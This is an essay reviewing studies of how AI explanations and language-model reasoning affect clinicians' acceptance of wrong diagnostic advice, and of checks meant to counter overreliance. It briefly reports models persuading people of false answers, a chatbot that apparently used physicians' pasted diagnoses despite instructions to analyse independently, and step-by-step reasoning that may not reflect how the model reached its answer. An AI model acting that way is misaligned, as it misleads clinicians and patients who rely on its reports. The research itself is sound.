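Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia about such a case. The clinicians saw alerts from an algorithm that predicts up to eight hours ahead that a patient will get worse. Two methods each listed three main factors behind an alert. For one patient, one method ranked the vital sign that had triggered the alarm as the most important factor, and the other left it out.

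The clinicians mostly did not mind such disagreements as long as the alert was accurate. They valued explanations that matched their own thinking, and one senior doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth". This suggests that clinicians judge explanations partly by how plausible they are, which is a poor guide to whether they are faithful.

But clinicians can accept a poor explanation and still check the patient. One senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously and try to find out what was wrong even if the explanation was "not that great". If clinicians treat an alert as a reason to go to the bedside, an unfaithful explanation may do little harm. The alerts in the interviews were all correct, so Rahman and colleagues could not learn how clinicians would respond to a convincing explanation of a false alarm.

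*In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation's faithfulness is largely irrelevant to individual decisions, because knowing how a model reached an answer is different from knowing whether the answer is right. The chest X-ray experiment supports this up to a point. Radiologists wrote the advice and drew the boxes, so there was no model for the boxes to represent faithfully, but they still changed physicians' accuracy.

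Faithfulness does matter when a clinician uses an explanation to find a flaw in the model itself. The heatmaps that highlighted bones instead of lungs could alert clinicians to the model's bias only because they reflected what the model was doing.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Researchers could attach different explanations to the same wrong advice and measure how often clinicians accept it. The table shows the predicted effect of each mechanism alone on acceptance, compared with giving no explanation.

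| Explanation of the wrong advice | Sign of competence | Narrower search | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Empty statement** | More overreliance | No change | No change |
| **Box around a real but misread shadow** | More overreliance | More overreliance | Little change |
| **Note that names a rival diagnosis** | More overreliance | Less overreliance | Less, if the rival is easy to test |
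| **Quoted value that the record contradicts** | More overreliance | More overreliance | Less overreliance |

Researchers could test the effect of mistaking an approximation for the AI's real reasoning by showing all participants the same heat map and telling only some of them that it is approximate.

In practice, several mechanisms probably operate at once, which may be one reason why the clinical experiments found small and uncertain effects.

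### Can an explanation justify checking less?

Even if explanations do lead physicians to check less, physicians may not be right to do so. Ferrario and Loi argue that they are not, in these steps:

1. An explanation fosters trust only if it justifies the belief that the AI is trustworthy and, through that belief, leads the physician to check less.
2. An AI's trustworthiness consists in its reliability.
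3. Explanations do not measure reliability. Tests on many cases do, and they work just as well for an AI that nobody can explain.
4. A physician can use explanations to catch the AI's mistakes, but this is itself a form of checking.
5. Explanations therefore don't justify checking less.

Ferrario and Loi illustrate the fourth step with a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about whether a skin lesion is cancer. He hesitates to overrule the AI because it is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience. Then he sees from a heat map that the pixels that most influenced the AI are far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgment. The explanation is useful because it gives him something more to check.

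His reasoning depends on the heat map being faithful. Even a faithful map would show only that the AI had a bad reason for its diagnosis, and the diagnosis could still be right.

Ferrario and Loi accept that explanations may lead some physicians to check less, so experiments that find this would not refute their argument. They conclude that explanations can support a patient's trust in the physician and the AI as a pair. The patient can trust the pair partly because the physician doesn't fully trust the AI.

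This arrangement requires the physician to keep questioning the AI, which may be hard to sustain. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* builds on Ferrario and Loi's work and argues that trust and the careful use of explanations require incompatible attitudes. A physician has to think critically about an explanation to use it well, but trusting the AI means putting questions about its reliability out of her mind. The paper suggests that one solution may be to have different people evaluate the explanations and trust the AI.

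Findings are mixed on whether people stop using explanations once they trust an AI. The Australian clinicians expected explanations to matter less as they became familiar with a tool. But in the fact-checking study, people who trusted the AI more used its explanations slightly more and the underlying evidence less. They may have treated the explanations as a replacement for the evidence.

The third step of Ferrario and Loi's argument is open to question because some explanations do give information about reliability. Bansal and colleagues mention a healthcare model whose global explanations showed that it treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk of death from pneumonia. Medical experts suspected that the model had learned a misleading pattern. A physician who knew this would have good reason to check the model's predictions for patients with asthma, even if its overall accuracy was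 high. Ferrario and Loi could reply that developers should find such faults before a hospital uses the model, and that only tests can show whether the corrected version is reliable. This reply is reasonable for faults that developers find in time.

A harder objection to answer is that a good explanation can make a brief check sufficient. A physician deciding whether to stop the potassium tablets can look up a single value, when she might otherwise have to read through a week of results. She is then justified in spending less time checking.

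This shows that an explanation can justify a shorter check, even if it can't justify skipping the check. It doesn't strictly refute Ferrario and Loi, because the physician could shorten her check in the same way even if she thought the program was poor.

Whether a shorter check is justified depends on how many mistakes it catches. Suppose a program is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and a physician who checks each case for two minutes catches eight of the mistakes. If the program quotes values she can look up, she might need only 15 seconds per case and still catch eight. If it draws boxes, she might also take 15 seconds but catch only three, the ones where the box contains nothing suspicious. Either kind of explanation would save her almost three hours, but with the boxes she would miss five more mistakes. A hospital that measured only how long she spent checking would see no difference between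 the two.

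## Does the written reasoning of language models have the same effect?

Written reasoning sometimes leads clinicians to accept more wrong advice. In one experiment with chest X-rays, they agreed with wrong advice more often when it came with a mostly accurate written explanation. In another experiment, radiologists followed a language model's wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as without it, but far more often when the model listed five possible diagnoses. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the comparisons within each experiment are a better guide than the exact percentages.

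A language model is a program that generates text, such as ChatGPT. Suppose a language model reads the X-ray of the man with the cough and gives the physician a paragraph instead of a diagnosis and a box. According to the paragraph, there is a shadow with blurred edges in the right lower lobe, which fits pneumonia, and a tumour is less likely because the man has not lost weight. She could glance at a diagnosis and ignore a box, but the paragraph combines the advice with the argument for it.

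The paragraph also makes several claims. She can look up the man's weight in seconds, and if it is correct, she may believe the rest, including the blurred edges, which are harder to judge. The diagnosis could still be wrong even if every detail were true, and the paragraph would read just as smoothly if a detail were wrong.

### An answer, a list or a chain of reasons

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists were asked to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and CT or MRI scans. The experiment ran in late 2025 with a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or to see one of three kinds of output: a bare answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons for and against each, or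 a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

One patient was a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in her liver. The step-by-step version correctly named melanoma of the eye and set out the evidence under six headings. The list put "metastatic carcinoma" first and did not include melanoma. The bare answer took three sentences to suggest cancer that had spread, probably from the eye. Such answers averaged 63 words, so the experiment actually compares short explanations with long ones.

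| Output | Average length | Model's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right diagnosis | Followed wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bare answer** | 63 words | 15 of 20 | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| **List of five** | 209 words | 13 of 20 | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| **Step-by-step reasoning** | 189 words | 16 of 20 | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

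The ranges in the last two columns come from separate figures for accurate and inaccurate explanations. Only step-by-step reasoning clearly improved on working without AI (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). It also improved on the bare answer by 7.2 points (P = 0.040).

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this when reasoning is compared with a list, but not when it is compared with a bare answer. The published percentages imply that radiologists followed wrong diagnoses in 28 of 92 readings with reasoning (30 percent) and in 34 of 120 with the bare answer (28 percent). By a rough calculation that treats every reading as independent, reasoning could have changed this share by anything from a decrease of about 10 percentage points to an increase of about 14.

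The 7.2-point gain came from the cases where the model was right. The radiologists gave the same correct diagnosis as the model in 74 percent of all readings with reasoning and 67 percent with the bare answer, a difference as large as the whole gain. The model diagnosed one more patient correctly when it had to reason step by step, and the radiologists accepted its correct diagnoses slightly more often.

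The researchers tried to separate these two causes. When they adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, reasoning still had an advantage over the bare answer (P = 0.016). Among patients for whom all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94 percent with reasoning, 96 percent with the list and 90 percent with the bare answer, and reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. These were mostly easy cases, which radiologists without AI diagnosed correctly 78 percent of the time.

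The result for lists is more worrying. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that physicians stop thinking of other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete. This seems to contradict Pham and colleagues' prediction that naming a rival diagnosis should widen a physician's search, but the list mostly gave reasons to dismiss the rivals it named. In the woman's case, it described its first diagnosis as the "best fit", gave reasons why each of the others was less likely, and included no test that would tell them apart.

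The format may not be the only reason, because the three groups did not see the same errors. The list was wrong about seven patients, compared with four or five for the other outputs, and its extra errors may have been more believable. Rejecting the first suggestion was also less likely to help than in the antidepressant experiment, where the other four drugs were all reasonable. Here the correct diagnosis appeared lower on the list for only three of the seven patients.

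### True descriptions and wrong diagnoses

An explanation can describe an X-ray accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with AI advice that was wrong 30 percent of the time. Each participant saw some advice with no explanation, some with a heatmap, some with a written explanation and some with both. A purpose-built model trained on real radiology reports generated the text, and three radiologists rated the accuracy of every explanation.

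When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. The harm was clearest when the explanation was relatively accurate. Participants were then 10.1 percent more likely to agree with the wrong advice than if they had seen no explanation. Written explanations can cause the same problem as the shadow in the box.

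Participants preferred the written explanations to the heatmaps. They also judged the AI with heatmaps to be 17 percent less accurate than the one with text, although the researchers had made all four AIs equally accurate. This fits the idea that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence, and suggests that they take text as a stronger sign than a heatmap.

Participants also spent longer on each X-ray with a text explanation (43 seconds) than with no explanation (36 seconds). The simple trust metric divides by time, so the extra reading would have lowered the score even as participants accepted more wrong advice. Anyone using the metric to compare a box with a text explanation could easily conclude that the text was safer.

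Kayser and colleagues did not randomly vary the quality of the text for a given X-ray, so wrong advice with accurate text may also have been more believable to begin with. A stricter experiment would give some physicians a strong argument for a wrong diagnosis and others a weak argument for the same diagnosis. Outside medicine, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models were very effective at persuading people about science questions by argument alone, even when they defended false answers. When people could get feedback from elsewhere, the model's persuasiveness depended on its record with them, but physicians seldom get such feedback quickly.

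### When physicians read the sources

Some medical language models cite passages from guidelines and textbooks, which should let physicians check the advice against something other than the model's own words. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), with 46 physicians in dermatology and a system built on Llama 4 Scout. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw the system's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and gave a final answer.

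Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But in 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. The physician kept her own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where she judged that no passage supported the system's answer, compared with only 8 of the 23 where she judged that at least one did.

The software made these physicians assess the sources before they could continue, so they were not simply trusting the system, but they still gave up right answers. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question. A physician who sees that the passage is on the right topic may feel that she has verified the answer.

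The effect of the citations is less certain than those figures suggest. The physicians judged for themselves whether a passage was supportive, so that judgment wasn't randomly assigned. Doubt about her first answer could have made a physician both more likely to find the passages supportive and more likely to switch. The study also had no group that saw the system's answers without citations, so it can't show whether citations led physicians to keep more or fewer of their right answers.

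### Are physicians harder to persuade than patients?

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* that written explanations had a large effect on people without medical training. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. One AI model made predictions, and for some participants GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, explained them in writing.

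Correct predictions raised accuracy by 13.4 points with a written explanation and by 8.6 points without one. Wrong predictions lowered it by 21.1 points with an explanation and by 14.6 points without one (P = 0.035 for the extra loss). One explanation for an unusual but harmless mole included the words "the shape of one half does not match the other half". This is a warning sign of melanoma, and the mole did look somewhat irregular.

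The same researchers gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. Wrong predictions did not detectably lower their accuracy, whatever the explanation. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall. Xu suggests there that experts can test an explanation against what they know, while less experienced people may treat it as another reason to believe the AI.

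This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. On their own, the physicians ranked the right disease first only 11.5 percent of the time, so they had few right answers to abandon. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have lowered the average accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also found that medical students deferred to the AI more than physicians did on the same task. They counted a participant as deferential if the AI was also right on every image the participant got right. But each participant saw only two or three images that the AI got wrong. If those images were about as hard as the others, a physician who ignored the AI would still have had roughly a three in four chance of getting them all wrong and being counted as deferential. The same problem affects their finding that more physicians were deferential when the AI's explanation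 came before their own diagnosis.

### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

A randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), was closer to the way physicians use chatbots, because participants could decide whether to look at the advice. It took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the patients.

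About 70 percent of the participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians in the group with planted errors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent in the other group. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For their first-choice diagnosis, physicians in the group with planted errors scored 76.1 percent, against 90.5 percent in the other group.

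These averages appear to cover all six patients, although only three came with faulty advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the 14.4-point gap in first-choice diagnoses would be about 29 points on the patients with faulty advice. The gap was presumably even larger among physicians who consulted the advice. As in the chest X-ray experiments, everyone had access to AI, so the gap includes both the harm done by wrong advice and the missing benefit of correct advice.

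The trial can't show what part the written reasoning played, because the researchers varied whether the advice contained errors but not how the model explained it. According to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed them, and for sensible next steps. A physician could therefore lose points by adopting the model's wrong diagnosis, by repeating its bad reasons, or both, which makes the causes even harder to separate. A follow-up trial with ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warning signals and did not vary the explanation either.

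Physicians could still be swayed by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The study can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

### Drafts that physicians sent unchanged

When a language model drafts a message to a patient, the physician can send it as is, without having to turn the advice into a decision of her own. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a missed warning of a possible blood clot, and the attribution of a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when the child had a dangerous complication of diabetes. Neither this article nor the PcMED Project's summary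 names the model.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the four errors in AI-generated drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and between 35 and 45 percent sent each faulty draft without any edits. Only one physician corrected all four errors, yet 90 percent said they trusted the AI's performance.

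An unedited draft is more direct evidence than a fast answer that a physician accepted AI advice without checking it, but it isn't proof. The physician may have read the draft closely, compared it with the patient's message and seen nothing wrong. Edits don't prove that a physician checked the draft either. For each faulty draft, at most nine physicians sent it unchanged and at least 13 missed the error, so at least four edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counted edited drafts as checked would overestimate how much its physicians check.

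The simulation had no group that wrote replies without AI, so some physicians might have missed the blood clot or the sick child anyway. The physicians in the simulation were also less selective than physicians seem to be at work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real pilots, clinicians used few of the AI drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. Real drafts may have needed more obvious changes, or clinicians may take more care when a patient will read the message.

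### Reasons for an answer already chosen

Step-by-step reasoning often doesn't show how a model reached its answer, though a physician who reads it may think it does. In the skin experiment, GPT-4V explained predictions that a different model had made, so the text could not be a record of how that model reached them. The X-ray model that Kayser and colleagues built chose a diagnosis first and then wrote an explanation for it.

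Even when one language model produces both the answer and the reasons, their order matters because the model writes from beginning to end. In the step-by-step output for the woman with the blind eye, the diagnosis came in the first sentence and the evidence followed, so the written reasons can't have led the model to the diagnosis. They might still match what the model computed beforehand, but the text doesn't guarantee it. Spitzer and colleagues themselves warn that explanations can be unfaithful to a model's decision, and are then of little help in verifying its reasoning.

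A physician can still use unfaithful reasoning to check an answer if the reasoning makes claims about the patient that she can test. But a mistake in the reasoning doesn't always mean the answer is wrong. In the radiology experiment, the published percentages imply that the model gave accurate reasoning for eight patients and diagnosed all eight correctly. It gave inaccurate reasoning for the other twelve and still diagnosed eight of them correctly. A radiologist who rejected every diagnosis that came with inaccurate reasoning would have avoided four wrong diagnoses but also rejected eight right ones. The radiologists in the experiment accepted right diagnoses 94 percent of the time when the reasoning was inaccurate and 91 percent when it was accurate, so they were probably judging the diagnosis more than the reasoning.

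## What makes clinicians check more, and what does it cost?

Some measures make people follow wrong advice less often, but they can also make people reject correct advice more often. The most promising measure is a warning about the particular piece of advice, which improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning in a 2026 trial. Asking clinicians to record their own judgment first has had mixed results, and there is little evidence that training or feedback helps them catch errors. Rejecting correct advice matters most when the AI is usually right. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, a check that catches three in five of its errors improves accuracy only if it overturns less than about 3 percent of the correct advice.

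### Making people stop and think

*Cognitive forcing* means adding a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick, habitual thinking. Medicine already uses checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions for AI advice:

- The advice stayed hidden until the person clicked to see it.
- The person decided first, then saw the advice and could change the decision.
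- The person waited 30 seconds for the advice while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

The 199 participants were members of the public. For each picture of a meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. All the advice came with an explanation, and for comparison some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately.

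When the AI was wrong, people chose the ingredient it recommended 48 percent of the time with forcing and 64 percent without. They chose the right ingredient 27 percent of the time with forcing and 8 percent without. But people who had no AI chose correctly 49 percent of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

Forcing barely changed accuracy across all the meals (57 percent with it, 56 percent without). These averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 percent. A drop that small could be chance, but if it is real, losses on right advice cancelled most of the gains on wrong advice. If the AI had been wrong in 5 percent of meals instead of 25, the same changes would have lowered overall accuracy.

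People also found the forcing versions more complex to use. The more they liked and trusted a version, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that chose software by its users' ratings might well choose the riskier design.

Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people got both choices right 2 percent of the time without forcing and 11 percent with it, while the others improved only from 3 to 6 percent. But both groups improved by similar amounts on the choice of ingredient alone (21 and 17 percentage points), so the evidence for this worry is weak.

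### Clinicians who judge first

In the version that researchers have tested most with clinicians, the clinician records a judgment before seeing the advice and can then compare the two.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. An AI flagged the findings it rated as likely. Eleven radiologists saw the flags immediately, and eight saw them only after recording their own diagnoses.

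Radiologists agreed with 71 percent of the flags when they saw them immediately and 65 percent when they made their own judgment first. On findings where experts seldom disagree, radiologists who judged first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66 percent against 62) but less often when it was right (94 percent against 96). There were too few radiologists to be certain of either difference. If both are real and the AI is right about 95 of 100 findings, judging first loses about two right answers per 100 findings and gains about 0.2.

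The drop in agreement also came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's care. Radiologists agreed with 65 percent of the flags on critical findings when they judged first and 67 percent when they didn't.

Radiologists who judged the images before seeing the AI's flags changed their minds on only 5 percent of the findings where they and the AI disagreed. They rated the AI as useful for 17 percent of the images, compared with 36 percent among those who saw the flags immediately. They also felt the AI slowed them down more, although both groups spent about 190 seconds per image. Judging first may have helped them ignore the advice more than it helped them evaluate it.

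The newest clinical test is even less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants read that the AI was 96 percent accurate, but it was right on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the second ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants classified each sound themselves before seeing the AI's answer.

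Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. On the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong, participants who had judged first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they were still giving up right answers for wrong ones (negative consultations) despite being required to judge first.

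Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, since their confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in it. That would be sensible when disagreeing with a system that is supposedly 96 percent accurate. Judging first reveals the disagreement but provides no new evidence about whose answer is right. Participants could only replay the same recording, while a physician on a ward could examine the patient again or order an ultrasound of the heart.

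In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either from the start or after writing down their own answers. Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85 percent and those who answered first scored 82 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did 8.9 percent better (P = 0.026). The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial measures how judging first affects performance when the advice is mostly good, but not how well it protects against bad advice.

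Judging first took an extra 57 seconds per case, on top of about ten and a half minutes, but this difference could also be due to chance. Excluding six physicians who had not followed the instructions raised the difference to 92 seconds and made it statistically significant. A third of the physicians who judged first asked the AI nothing beyond the required steps, compared with 11 percent of the others.

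The trial also exposed a problem specific to chatbots. Physicians who judged the case before consulting the chatbot pasted their answers into it along with the case. The chatbot had instructions to analyse the case independently, but the transcripts suggested that it used the physicians' answers anyway. When a physician has given a chatbot her diagnosis, its agreement is much weaker confirmation than she may think.

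### Warning about a particular case

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the 2026 follow-up to Qazi and colleagues' trial of planted errors, tested a warning that could show physicians which advice to doubt, which a general reminder that AI makes mistakes can't do. In the study, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

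The trial used two cues. A general cue showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a specific cue gave each recommendation a traffic light and a numerical rating. According to the trial's registration, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each gave a confidence rating for the recommendation. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 percent, and green if it was 100 percent. The control group saw only the recommendations.

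Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence that a change to the display can reduce the harm from wrong advice, although the benefit could be very small. The two cues always appeared together, so the trial can't show whether the traffic light caused the improvement.

The overall score also can't show whether physicians discounted correct advice. If the cues made no difference on the three cases with correct advice, physicians must have gained about 15 points on the cases with faulty advice. If the cues lowered their scores by 5 points on the cases with correct advice, they gained about 20 on the others. The registration includes a plan to compare the effect across the different signals, which would help answer this question.

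The effect of the cues on correct advice matters because half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong. Suppose instead that only 5 in 100 recommendations are faulty, and that the cues add 15 points on those. The average gain would be about 0.75 points, and a loss of about 0.8 points on correct advice would cancel it. A green light that appears only at 100 percent confidence could easily cause such a loss, because much of the correct advice would come with an orange light.

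Physicians may also have trusted the light instead of checking the advice. A physician who rejects a recommendation because the light is red has used another source, which counts as verification, but she may not have looked at the patient's results again. If she accepts everything with a green light, she has moved her simple trust from one AI to three others. That could still be an improvement if the three models catch most errors. But planted errors may be easier for the models to catch than an AI's natural mistakes, especially since GPT-5.1 was rating advice from its own model family.

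### Withholding doubtful advice

Another approach is *selective prediction*, in which the software withholds advice that is likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested it with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients. As in the group's earlier experiment with biased models, the patients had acute respiratory failure. They could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these.

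Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Some clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For others, the software replaced doubtful predictions with the message "the model defers to you" but still showed the predictions for the patient's other conditions. The table covers only the conditions the AI tended to get wrong.

| | Right treatment decision | Treated unnecessarily | Needed treatment missed |
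|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| **Wrong predictions shown** | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| **Wrong predictions withheld** | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about the level without AI, but missed treatment stayed about 11 points higher than when clinicians worked alone. The paper's full title says that selective prediction "increases false negatives", which is true only in comparison with no AI, since clinicians missed just as many treatments when they were shown the wrong predictions.

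The clinicians apparently didn't treat the AI's deferrals as neutral, even though they had to confirm before continuing that a deferral meant the patient might or might not have the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read a deferral as evidence against the condition, or that the conditions the AI did mention came to mind more easily. If an AI reports that a man with a cough probably has heart failure but defers on pneumonia, his physician may treat the heart failure and forget to prescribe an antibiotic.

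Clinicians who had used decision support before did as well with withheld predictions as without AI (61 percent in both cases). Those who hadn't did 9 percentage points worse with withheld predictions than without AI. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so experience with software may not explain the difference. The survey took a median of 20 minutes with withheld predictions and 19 without, so the main drawback of withholding them was missed treatments rather than added time.

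Real software would probably do worse. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. A hospital's program could only use its own uncertainty estimates, so it would show some wrong predictions that had low uncertainty and withhold some good advice.

### Training and feedback

Training is the least intrusive measure because it happens before the clinician sees any patients. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, 20 Dutch radiologists each took one of two tutorials on an AI that looks for lung nodules in CT scans. Both tutorials used three scans to show what the AI did well, where it raised false alarms and what it missed. The "reflective" version added four questions about the AI's abilities, with feedback on the answers.

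The radiologists' scores on a test of how well they understood the AI rose from 5.7 to 8.6 out of 11. The reflective tutorial was no better than the simpler one at improving these scores or the radiologists' later use of the advice. With ten people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The study also can't show whether training changes reliance, because everybody took a tutorial.

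All the radiologists recorded their own assessment of each scan before they saw the AI's. They seldom changed their follow-up advice afterwards, but seven of the 12 changes corrected a mistake and only one introduced one. So they were selective about which of the AI's advice to accept, but nobody knows whether the tutorials made them selective. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors could still mislead physicians who had received 20 hours of AI training. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier clinical research in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than education did.

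Clinicians might also rely on AI more appropriately if they knew how its accuracy compared with their own. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* with eight radiologists who looked for prostate cancer in MRI scans. In the first round, the radiologists judged 75 scans alone and then saw the AI's answers. At least 30 days later, each received a report on their accuracy alone, the AI's accuracy, and their accuracy with its help. They had to answer a question about the report before starting a second round, in which they saw the AI's answer from the outset.

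On the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds, the radiologists were right 66 percent of the time before the feedback and 65 percent after it. The AI alone was right on 70 percent. The timing of the advice changed along with the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Still, the feedback didn't produce a large improvement, because a radiologist can learn from an overall average how often to believe the AI, but not on which scans.

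### When does a check pay?

Suppose a program is right about 95 of 100 patients, and a physician who accepts all its advice makes five mistakes. Checking helps when she corrects wrong advice, does harm when she overturns right advice, and takes time in either case. The average benefit per patient is:

*benefit = (1 − p) × c × H − p × f × h − t*

Here *p* is the share of advice that is right, *c* is the share of wrong advice that the check corrects, and *f* is the share of right advice that it overturns. *H* is the harm avoided by each correction, *h* is the harm done by overturning right advice, and *t* is the cost of the time spent checking.

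If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and we ignore the time checking takes, checking helps only if *f* is less than *c* divided by 19, because there are 19 right pieces of advice for every wrong one. A check that catches three of the five errors must therefore overturn fewer than three of the 95 right pieces of advice, and one that catches all five errors must overturn fewer than five.

This standard is hard to meet. The radiologists in the 2021 X-ray experiment rejected about one in ten pieces of correct advice, though they might have rejected fewer from a more accurate program. Even a skilled physician can fall short. If she is right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions and always prefers her own answer, she catches most of the program's errors but gets 90 out of 100 questions right, instead of the 95 she would get by accepting the program's advice.

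The next table shows how the benefit of a check falls as the program improves. The figures are for a hypothetical check that takes two minutes, catches 60 percent of wrong advice and overturns 1 percent of right advice.

| AI right | Errors caught per 100 patients | Right answers lost | Net errors avoided | Minutes per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **75%** | 15.0 | 0.8 | 14.3 | 14 |
| **90%** | 6.0 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 39 |
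| **95%** | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 98 |
| **99%** | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 | – |

It is reasonable to spend an hour and a half preventing a fatal drug error, but probably not correcting the description of a harmless cyst. At 99 percent, even this very careful check creates more errors than it prevents.

The physician can do much better if she looks further when she has a doubt instead of overruling the program. Suppose she spends 15 seconds on each of the 100 patients and doubts three of the five wrong diagnoses and ten of the 95 right ones. If she overrules the program on all 13, she corrects three mistakes but makes ten new ones. If she instead asks a colleague about those 13, at five minutes each, and the colleague is always right, she corrects the same three mistakes without making any new ones. This takes 90 minutes in total, or 30 minutes per corrected mistake.

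The two kinds of mistake are seldom equally harmful. If the program has cleared all 100 patients of lung cancer and five have it, the physician might order another scan for the 13 whose results she doubts. She would find three cancers and order ten unnecessary scans. Most patients would think that worthwhile, even if no colleague could narrow the list first.

### When low checking is reasonable

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that some critics argue a human reviewer only adds noise when an AI is consistently more accurate. Some evidence supports this. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, but participants with its help were right on only 81 percent. When the prostate radiologists overruled the AI, they were right 44 percent of the time in the first round and 35 percent in the second. Because the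 question was yes-or-no, they would have been right more often in those cases if they had accepted the AI's answer.

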